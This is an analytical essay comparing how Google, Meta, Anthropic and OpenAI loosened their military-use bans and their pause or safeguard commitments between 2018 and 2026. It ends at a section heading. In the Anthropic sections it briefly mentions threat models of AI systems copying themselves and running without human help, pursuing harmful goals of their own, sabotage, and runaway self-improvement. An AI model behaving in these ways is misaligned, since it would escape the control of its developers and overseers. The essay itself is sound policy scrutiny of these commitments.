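Google's ban grew out of a protest against Project Maven, a programme under which the company had been developing AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter opposing the work, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later, on 7 June 2018, Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles (CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

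The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, presented the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a post mainly about the company's annual report on the subject. The table compares the list with the post.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What its February 2025 post offers instead |
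|---|---|
| Technologies "likely to cause overall harm", unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | A promise to assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| Weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent |
| Technologies "whose purpose contravenes" international law and human rights | A promise to "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

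The principles now have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Hassabis and Manyika say that Google is updating the principles but never mention that the list is gone. News agencies noticed the removal at once, and by the next morning Fortune had published the AFP report as *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

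In 2018 Pichai wrote that Google would be willing to adapt its approach as it learned, which left room for a later change. But he also called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research", which would have encouraged an outsider to rely on them. Google had never published a procedure for changing the principles, so it did not break one when it changed them in 2025.

Hassabis told Time magazine in April 2025 that "nothing's changed about our principles" (Perrigo 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). In his view, the basic test has always been whether benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis cannot be right that nothing changed, because Hassabis himself announced changes to the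 principles.

The table shows that Hassabis is about half right. The balancing test and the reference to international law both date from 2018, but Google's principles then also included a ban on weapons that applied regardless of the benefits. Under the new text, Google may build a weapon if it judges that the benefits are large enough. A foreign government could predict fairly well what Google would refuse to build under the old rule, but now it would have to guess how Google's executives weigh the defence of democracies against the risk of harm.

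The 2018 list was also narrower than many people assumed. In the same post, Pichai promised to continue working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The weapons ban depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", and Google could have argued that the main purpose of software like Maven's is to sort footage, not to injure anyone. According to Perrigo, Google was selling its services to the American and Israeli militaries by 2024, including AI from DeepMind. Those sales did not necessarily breach the list, which did not rule out military customers in general.

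When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained an older and broader promise that the laboratory's technology would never be used for military purposes. Perrigo describes this condition as part of a contract, but it did not last either. Hassabis was the natural person to enforce it, but he had since become a senior Google executive and defended the new policy. Outsiders who had relied on the condition were not parties to it.

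Google has since taken on more military work. It received one of the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts, and in 2026 it agreed to provide its Gemini models for classified use. On 1 May the Pentagon announced several such agreements. DW counts seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, while EconoTimes counts eight in *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

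Accounts of Google's terms conflict. Turner, a critic who resigned over the deal after drafting 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures for the company, writes that it contains no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But according to a Kyodo report of 29 April, summarised in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), the agreement excludes both mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Both accounts could be accurate if the contract mentions these limits but gives Google no power to enforce them. Google has not published the text.

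### Meta makes an exception

Meta's Llama models are open, so anyone can download and run them, but Meta's acceptable use policy barred military uses. In autumn 2024, Reuters found that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama 2 for military purposes, and Meta called this "unauthorized" and contrary to its policy, as PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models* recounts.

That November Meta opened the same family of models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Some of the uses he described were routine, such as helping aircraft mechanics search maintenance documents, but others were closer to combat. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organisations,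 was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

Clegg mainly argued that some open model would become the world's standard, and that an American one would be better than a Chinese one. He left the ethics of military use to governments, which he said should use AI in line with international law. He did not mention the existing ban, although Gizmodo described the announcement as a shift away from Meta's policy. Meta publicised the new permission widely but did not present it as a change to an old rule. It was a quiet change in the sense used here, as were the other two companies' edits.

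Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama but made an exception for American forces, which it later widened to American allies. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) also describes headsets and other wearable devices that the company is developing with Anduril for American soldiers. The exception broke no rule because Meta had always been free to waive the policy.

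The ban had done little to stop anyone, since Meta has no practical way to take back a model once someone has downloaded it. But it did show which uses Meta was willing to endorse and support. After November 2024 a Chinese official could see that Meta still objected to military use by China's army but not by America's, and a rule that depends on who the customer is gives the other side no reason to hold back.

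### Why the companies changed their rules

The documents prove that the wording changed and when, and the companies' statements record the reasons they gave. Neither proves what the real reasons were. The later contracts do not settle the question, because a company that wanted military revenue and one that had honestly concluded that democracies needed its help would both remove the rule and then sign contracts.

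AFP pointed out that Google loosened its ban only weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The change of administration may have influenced the timing, but it cannot explain all three cases, because OpenAI and Meta changed their rules while Joe Biden was president. Competition is another possible explanation. Until February 2025 Google was the only one of the three that had not loosened its published ban, and every defence customer it declined could go elsewhere. No document shows that Google's executives reasoned this way.

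A better test is whether a company's stated reasons required the change it made. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reports Hassabis saying that Google could help defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. But the 2018 principles listed cybersecurity among the work Google would continue, and their ban on weapons did not cover protecting people from disease, so Google could have done both without changing the principles. OpenAI's DARPA project needed at most a one-line exception. Both companies cut more than their examples required, which suggests that they wanted room for other work, though perhaps not for any particular contract.

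The way the three companies presented the changes is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A company that dropped a rule for good reasons could be expected to name the rule and explain why it no longer fits, and none of them did so at the time. However, corporate announcements seldom draw attention to a deletion, whatever the motive.

### The case for the changes

There are good reasons to let an elected government's armed forces use AI, and OpenAI sets them out most fully in its July 2026 principles. It argues that decisions about force and intelligence belong to accountable public institutions, not to "a small group of private actors". It also argues that the balance of power may shift towards authoritarian states if they build their own systems while democracies cannot buy the best ones. Some critics accept part of this argument. Khlaaf told The Intercept in 2026 that she was worried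 about private companies deciding how a state limits its military.

The argument that decisions about force belong to governments is a persuasive reason for selling to the Pentagon, but a much less useful guide to what a company will refuse. If the argument is right, a company has little ground for a military pledge beyond obeying the law. OpenAI keeps several other limits, so it evidently does not accept the argument in full.

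Much military use of AI is harmless. Fortune (2024) described most of the Pentagon's work with generative AI as small projects and tests, with AI in general doing jobs such as labelling and sorting data. Read literally, OpenAI's old wording would have barred an army clerk from using its models to draft a memo. Few people would want a company to enforce that, but ignoring minor breaches makes the whole rule less credible. A company can enforce a ban limited to weapons without absurd results, so outsiders might reasonably trust such a ban more.

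This argument is a strong defence of narrowing OpenAI's rule in January 2024. It works less well for Google, which already had a narrower rule that allowed military recruitment, training and healthcare, and replaced it with case-by-case judgment. Schelling's advice to leave little room for discretion would favour Google's 2018 text over its 2025 one. It would also favour OpenAI's ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons" over its newer standard of "appropriate human judgment", which is much harder to apply.

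A refusal by Google to do military work prevents less than it would have in 2018, but refusals by the leading AI companies would still matter. Hassabis points to a more dangerous world and to the spread of capable models, many of them open, that any army can download. But he also told Time that open models were perhaps not quite as good as the best private ones. If free models were good enough for military work, the Pentagon would have had little reason to offer four companies up to $200 million each. The leading companies still have something that armed forces want and cannot easily get elsewhere.

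### What the changes mean for someone who relied on the old rules

Suppose that in 2023 an official in a foreign defence ministry argued against rushing a military language model into service, on the grounds that OpenAI would not supply the Pentagon. OpenAI then removed its ban on military use without notice. Eighteen months later it had a Pentagon contract, and about seven months after that it agreed to provide models for classified networks. The official would have had some time to change course, but only if someone on his staff had been checking OpenAI's policy page for changes or reading The Intercept.

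An official who relied on Google's list would have had about five months between its removal and the July 2025 contract. In both cases the wording changed before the large military contracts, which made the change a useful but unreliable warning. OpenAI was apparently working with DARPA before it changed its rule, and Meta's partners were already adapting Llama when Meta announced the exception.

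These reversals seem to be a reason for the official to discount the companies' other pledges, but not to treat them as worthless. Turner argues that each broken pledge makes the next one worth less, until it is worth nothing, but he is writing mainly about colleagues who had personally promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons and who stayed at Google after the Pentagon deal. Google's list stood for more than six and a half years, and Google gave up the Maven contract around the time it adopted the list. But the staff revolt had made that contract hard to keep, so the 2018 decision is weak evidence of how Google behaves when the only pressure comes from customers. OpenAI's ban gives even less reason to rely on a pledge, since the company loosened it once military work became a real prospect.

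The official should be more worried about which limits have survived. OpenAI's firmest promises concern surveillance of Americans or, in the July 2026 principles, any government's surveillance of people within its own borders. These promises protect citizens from their own state, but they don't protect a foreign country from American cyber operations, intelligence gathering or target selection, all of which OpenAI will consider case by case. The limit on autonomous weapons offers a foreign country some protection, but it does not rule out weapons that choose targets within bounds a human has set. The old rules covered a danger to foreign governments that the new ones mostly leave to American law and the companies' own judgment.

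## Case histories: the promises to stop if safeguards fall short

Unlike a ban on weapons work, which limits whom a company will sell to, a pause commitment limits what it will build. A developer that keeps one could lose its place among the leaders. Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. OpenAI has a narrower promise to halt work on its most dangerous models, but since April 2025 it has allowed itself to loosen its safeguard requirements if another developer goes ahead without comparable safeguards.

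### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had to have certain security measures ready before training an ASL-3 model, and further protections before releasing one.

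Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet these requirements. A pause would come about in steps:

1. Anthropic would test a model for signs of the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more hardware), and also every three months.
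2. It would design the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin, so that a model was unlikely to pass the real danger point between two tests.
3. If a test triggered and the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the risk.
4. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. This was a sensible answer to time inconsistency, because a company that has budgeted for a pause has less reason to back out when the time comes.

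Anthropic made only a narrow exception, saying it could "envisage a substantial loosening" of the rules in an extreme emergency. Its example was one in which a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. An ordinary commercial race would not have qualified. In a footnote, Anthropic also said it would not count other companies' language models when judging how much risk its own added, and wrote that a catastrophic risk from those models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours".

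### Version 2 widens the exception

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, replaced the emergency exception with a competitor clause. Under this clause, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The table compares the two.

| | Emergency exception (2023) | Competitor clause (2024) |
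|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct triggers it | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state | Any other actor at the frontier of AI |
| How great the danger must be | Imminent global catastrophe | "A serious risk for the world" |
| Role of governments | Anthropic consults them before it acts | Anthropic presses the US government to regulate |
| Risk from other companies' models | Does not excuse risk from Anthropic's | Makes Anthropic's added risk small, and so justifies weaker safeguards |

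This was a large change, and Anthropic put it in a footnote. The change log for version 2.0 lists eleven "most notable" changes but not this one. In the same log, Anthropic assures readers that it is maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the pause mechanism more openly. In a review of the policy's first year, it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin. It dropped the margin in version 2.0, saying that nobody could yet predict so precisely how a model's abilities would grow. That is a fair scientific point, but it also means Anthropic had promised more precision than it could deliver.

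In March 2025, Anthropic made a change that mattered more in the end. It dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, which was meant to ensure that it always knew in advance when it would next have to stop. Anthropic explained in version 2.1 of its policy that dangerous capabilities do not arrive grouped in neat levels. Within two months it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, with ASL-4 still almost entirely undefined. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company said it expected models that could help a state weapons programme to need ASL-4 safeguards, and planned to explain later what those were.

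Version 2.2 still contained a pause commitment, but a more flexible one than in 2023. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the company's security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely, and it no longer promised to arrange its finances for a pause.

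### What version 3.0 kept and what it moved

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It divided the old policy into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The main safeguard Anthropic kept was ASL-3, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, exemptions only for vetted users, constant testing to try to break the filters, and security against the theft of model weights. Anthropic may change the details but promises to keep the protections at least as strong. The harder requirements for more dangerous models became recommendations.

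| What a model can do | Version 2.2 required | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new and deadlier weapons | ASL-4 protections, still undefined | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Protection that would probably stop even well-funded attackers |
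| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and tests of the model's behaviour | A strong argument that neither state-backed users, nor insiders, nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

The second and third rows of the table show the retraction. Before February 2026, Anthropic promised either to have safeguards good enough for such models or to stop. It now promises to do certain safety work and to report how far that work falls short of what it thinks the industry needs.

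In a smaller change, the thresholds in version 3.0 cover only chemical and biological weapons, while those in version 2.2 also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. This change does not appear in the change log or the announcement.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 kept some promises to delay. An appendix covers "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic promises to delay such a model while the company has a clear lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors at that level can show they have contained the risk, it also promises to delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

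The next table shows what each version required Anthropic to do if it had a model that needed stronger safeguards and those safeguards were not ready. The last column applies to highly capable models.

| Situation | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Pause | Pause, or use equally good interim measures | Delay while the lead lasts |
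| All close competitors have shown strong safeguards | Pause | Same as above | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Nobody outside knows how good a close competitor's safeguards are | Pause | Same as above | No promise to delay |
| A close competitor lacks equivalent safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |

The third row shows the most important difference between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to stop unless a competitor was behaving dangerously. Under version 3.0, if competitors are close, it has to stop only if all of them have shown that they are behaving safely. Companies keep much of their safety and security work secret, so it is probably normal not to know whether competitors are behaving safely, and that uncertainty no longer requires Anthropic to stop.

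The requirement for evidence about *all* competitors is also hard to meet. Suppose four companies are close to Anthropic and each independently has an 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safeguards. The chance that all four do so is only about 41%. A careful competitor could therefore do everything Anthropic asks and still get no promise in return because another company kept its methods secret.

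### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the old requirements with two kinds of publication. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, model behaviour, safeguards against misuse and public policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to make a goal easier just because it has failed to reach it.

Anthropic's dated archive makes the Roadmap easier to track than most company pledges. In April 2026 the company reported that it had met two goals: launching its research projects on unconventional security methods, and finishing an internal report on how keeping user data for different periods would affect its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. A competitor can use this record to learn whether Anthropic does the safety work it announces, but not to predict whether Anthropic would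 hold back a model.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In each one, it has to assess the danger from its public models, and from internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If its practices later depart from what a report describes, it has to disclose the noteworthy changes.

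Some decisions also need more approval than before. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under version 2.2, the Trust could only give advice before Anthropic lowered its safeguards. When this extra approval is required, Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

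Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. None of Anthropic's models met that condition in February 2026, although the company was already running trial reviews.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. It wrote that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

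The argument is reasonable, but it does not explain the whole change. Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a careless competitor was about to overtake it. Version 3.0 also allows it to go ahead when a competitor is close and nobody knows how careful that competitor is. A company could defend that too, since waiting for proof of carelessness might mean waiting until the competitor had won, but Anthropic does not make this case separately.

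Anthropic had also rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it refused to let the danger from other companies' models excuse the danger from its own, citing the risk of a race to the bottom. The collective action problem was not new in 2026, but Anthropic said it had become less hopeful that others would join in. It had expected governments to see the dangers by the time models reached the higher levels, and to help with safeguards that no company could build alone. Instead, it wrote, policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

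Anthropic also argued that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements at all. It cited the research institute RAND, which has found that SL5, the top level on its scale for the security of model weights, is "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. This finding gives Anthropic's argument limited support, because for the most dangerous capabilities in version 3.0, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, one level lower. Anthropic had also never defined ASL-4, so outsiders cannot check whether the old policy's requirements were impossible to meet.

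Anthropic considered the easier option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. A competitor should give it some credit for that, because a company that kept the words "we commit to pause" but made them meaningless would have misled people for longer.

The company's final reason is that the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

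When a pause commitment depends on a blurred threshold, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to find that it has not, because crossing it means stopping work. Version 2.2 dealt with this by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold whenever the company could not show otherwise, and Anthropic says it took that precaution in practice. But when it decided on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a junior AI researcher, it added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

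Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold. The timing looks bad, but there is no sign that the change spared Anthropic an immediate pause. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to have ASL-3 security and to write a detailed account of the risk that its models were pursuing harmful goals of their own. It had already activated ASL-3 protections for relevant models and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

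Version 3.0 has not removed the incentive to underrate a model's capabilities, though. If Anthropic finds that a model is highly capable, it may have to submit to outside review and, if the company leads the field, delay the model. Anthropic's own staff still decide whether a model meets the definition of highly capable.

GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. It also valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, although both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. But it worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. In its view, whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

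The preference for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway, but nobody can know whether it would have. The company had met its ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, so the evidence up to then was that the policy worked when its demands were moderate. Even a promise that a company is only fairly likely to keep can restrain it, because breaking the promise openly would be embarrassing. Withdrawing the promise in advance removes that restraint.

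### Did the old policy ever bind Anthropic?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from what he called "binding ourselves to the mast". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, which had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have got a different impression.

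Karnofsky is right that the company could always amend the policy. In 2023 Anthropic called it a framework that would "evolve over time" and set out a procedure for changes. The announcement reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* was also a little softer than the policy, since it described a system that "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

His claim that the warning about other developers was always there is weaker. It is accurate from October 2024, when Anthropic added the competitor clause. The 2023 text had only the emergency exception, and a competitor's lack of a similar policy would not have come close to triggering it. Anthropic also told readers in 2023 that most amendments would be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level or slightly modifying the tests, and it mentioned a substantial loosening only as a response to an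 emergency.

Anthropic's own description of the old policy also counts against him. In the introduction to version 3.0, the company wrote that the previous policy had committed it to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. Most outsiders had understood the pledge that way, although this reading leaves out the competitor clause in the previous version's footnote.

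Much of this dispute is about two meanings of "bind". The pause commitment bound Anthropic's staff while it was in force, since ignoring it would have broken the company's own rules, but it never stopped the board from changing those rules. A competitor that read only the summary in 2023 would reasonably have been surprised in 2026, but the amendment procedure showed that the commitment would last only as long as the board wanted to keep it.

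### Four revisions in less than five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The revisions are short, and the company explains each of them.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Rewords the threshold for automated AI research; makes clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust |
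| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewords the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; changes who sees unredacted Risk Reports; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

The threshold for automated AI research defines a highly capable model and so determines when the remaining promises to delay apply. In version 3.0, a model met this threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold was met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress was twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation.

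Doubling the rate here means fitting two years' worth of progress into one, which is quite extreme. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made the second route to the threshold harder to meet. It also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. If progress from other sources slowed and AI made up the difference, leaving the overall pace unchanged, that could have counted as crossing the threshold under version 3.1 but no longer does. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall pace might well continue without speeding up.

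The new definition may describe the danger better. But it also lets Anthropic do more of its research with AI before its promises to delay take effect, and Anthropic made the change as that research was becoming more automated. A competitor that relies on those promises has to track changes to the definition as well as to the promises.

The May revision made the threshold harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model must now be able to stand in for a scarce, world-leading weapons specialist, where before it only had to help an expert team significantly. But the weapons now need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, rather than far worse.

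Version 3.4 also weakened a check inside the company. Version 3.0 had promised all staff with regular clearance an unredacted copy of each Risk Report, which Anthropic presented as a safeguard against misleading cuts in the public version. Since July, Anthropic has promised full copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. With 200 people having access to the full report, a serious deception would still be hard to hide.

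Anthropic gave up nothing by making its freedom to pause explicit in version 3.1, since no policy had ever forbidden it to be more careful than required. In November 2026, it used that freedom when it announced a pause in general releases.

### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

OpenAI issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. Under it, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities in three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each category has a "High" and a "Critical" level. OpenAI will not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them.

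That last promise is a pause commitment with the same weakness as Anthropic's old one. OpenAI has not written the Critical safeguards, and it expects to update the framework again before any of its models reaches that level. A competitor or foreign government that relied on the halt would be relying on a rule that OpenAI had said it would probably revise before using.

The competitor clause comes under the heading "Marginal risk". If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it accepts several further conditions:

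- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI listed the clause in its change log, but as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", which is a mild description of permission to weaken safeguards. It gave general reasons for the rewrite, saying that more capable models need more planning, that it now releases models more often, that more companies are building advanced AI and that it has learned from experience. None of these specifically justifies the clause. OpenAI comes closest to justifying it when it observes that another company's release could raise the risk to the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards achieve.

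The framework also allows a similar result in a less conspicuous way. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This is part of the ordinary procedure. The conditions in the competitor clause do not apply to it, so OpenAI would not have to stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might learn that a competitor's model had influenced a decision.

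### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Persuasion had been its own category, and OpenAI disclosed the removal in the change log. It said the framework now covers only severe harms, as OpenAI defines them, and that persuasion risks do not meet its criteria. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

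Manipulating public opinion would probably fail the last of these tests, since the damage tends to build up slowly and people can argue back. The damage is also hard to measure in deaths or dollars. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

This looks more like a retraction than a rewrite. The remaining rules mostly govern what customers may do and how OpenAI responds to abuse. They do not commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a new model is before release, or to holding the model back if the result is alarming, so a foreign government worried about propaganda aimed at its voters has lost the part of the pledge that mattered most to it.

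Anthropic did not track persuasion either, and explained in version 2.2 that nobody yet understood the risk well enough to include it. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower category for further research, arguing that much of the relevant knowledge is secret and the materials are hard to obtain. But it gave self-improving AI its own category, with a halt at the Critical level, so the rewrite did not only loosen its commitments.

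### The two competitor clauses compared

Anthropic and OpenAI both had competitor clauses from April 2025 until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its clause with the appendix to version 3.0.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Anthropic, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What frees the company | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A competitor is close, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all close competitors are safe |
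| Evidence required | None specified | "Rigorously confirm" | None for going ahead; clear or strong evidence before a duty to delay applies |
| Who decides | Apparently the board, after consulting the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if competitors' risk is a major part of the case |
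| What it must publish | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own | The adjustment, and evidence that it is still more careful than the competitor | A Risk Report comparing its safeguards with competitors' |
| Can existing safeguards fall? | Yes, with no lower limit | Yes, but not to the competitor's level | ASL-3 protections should not; stronger ones may never arrive |

In all three arrangements, the company that benefits from the finding also makes it. OpenAI sets itself the highest standard of proof, which matters because a company that invoked its clause by mistake could start a race. But OpenAI's chief executive has more personal control than Anthropic's. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group, can overrule it and can decide without it.

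OpenAI also has the best publication rule, because its pledge to announce an adjustment would give a competitor or a foreign government a clear event to watch for. Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much more information, but they are long and partly redacted, and readers have to work out from them whether the company has gone ahead with safeguards that it considers inadequate for the industry.

Under OpenAI's clause, the least careful developer determines how far safeguards could fall. Suppose a company released a model that could help a novice make a known virus, and its only protection was a filter that users could switch off. OpenAI could then weaken its own protections until they were only slightly better than that filter. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is freely available, a second can seem to add little danger. If the first company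 had published its model for anyone to download, OpenAI could use the same justification indefinitely.

One benefit of OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is that two companies with the same clause could not lead each other to weaken their safeguards, since each would have to remain more careful than the other. Only a third company without such a rule could lead both to do so. Anthropic's earlier clause had no such limit, so two companies using it could each have cited the other's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower their own.

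Under its present policy, Anthropic has promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections even if competitors are careless. But those protections were designed for models that could help people with basic technical training, and a competitor deciding how fast to build something much more dangerous needs to know what Anthropic will do at that stage. Anthropic has promised to wait only if it is clearly ahead or every close competitor has shown its safeguards to be strong. Otherwise, it has promised only to publish its reasoning and get the necessary approvals.

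## Systematic studies: framework comparisons, ratings and compliance audits

Journalists and critics wrote about Google's list and Anthropic's pause commitment largely because the companies had dropped them. A rival deciding how far to trust AI companies in general also needs to know about the pledges that never made the news. Three studies help because each applied the same test to a set of companies. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, compared the wording of their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on their safety practices more broadly. Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford checked what companies had done about their 2023 commitments to the White House. None of the three set out to measure how often companies withdraw pledges, and their numbers are easy to overinterpret.

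### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

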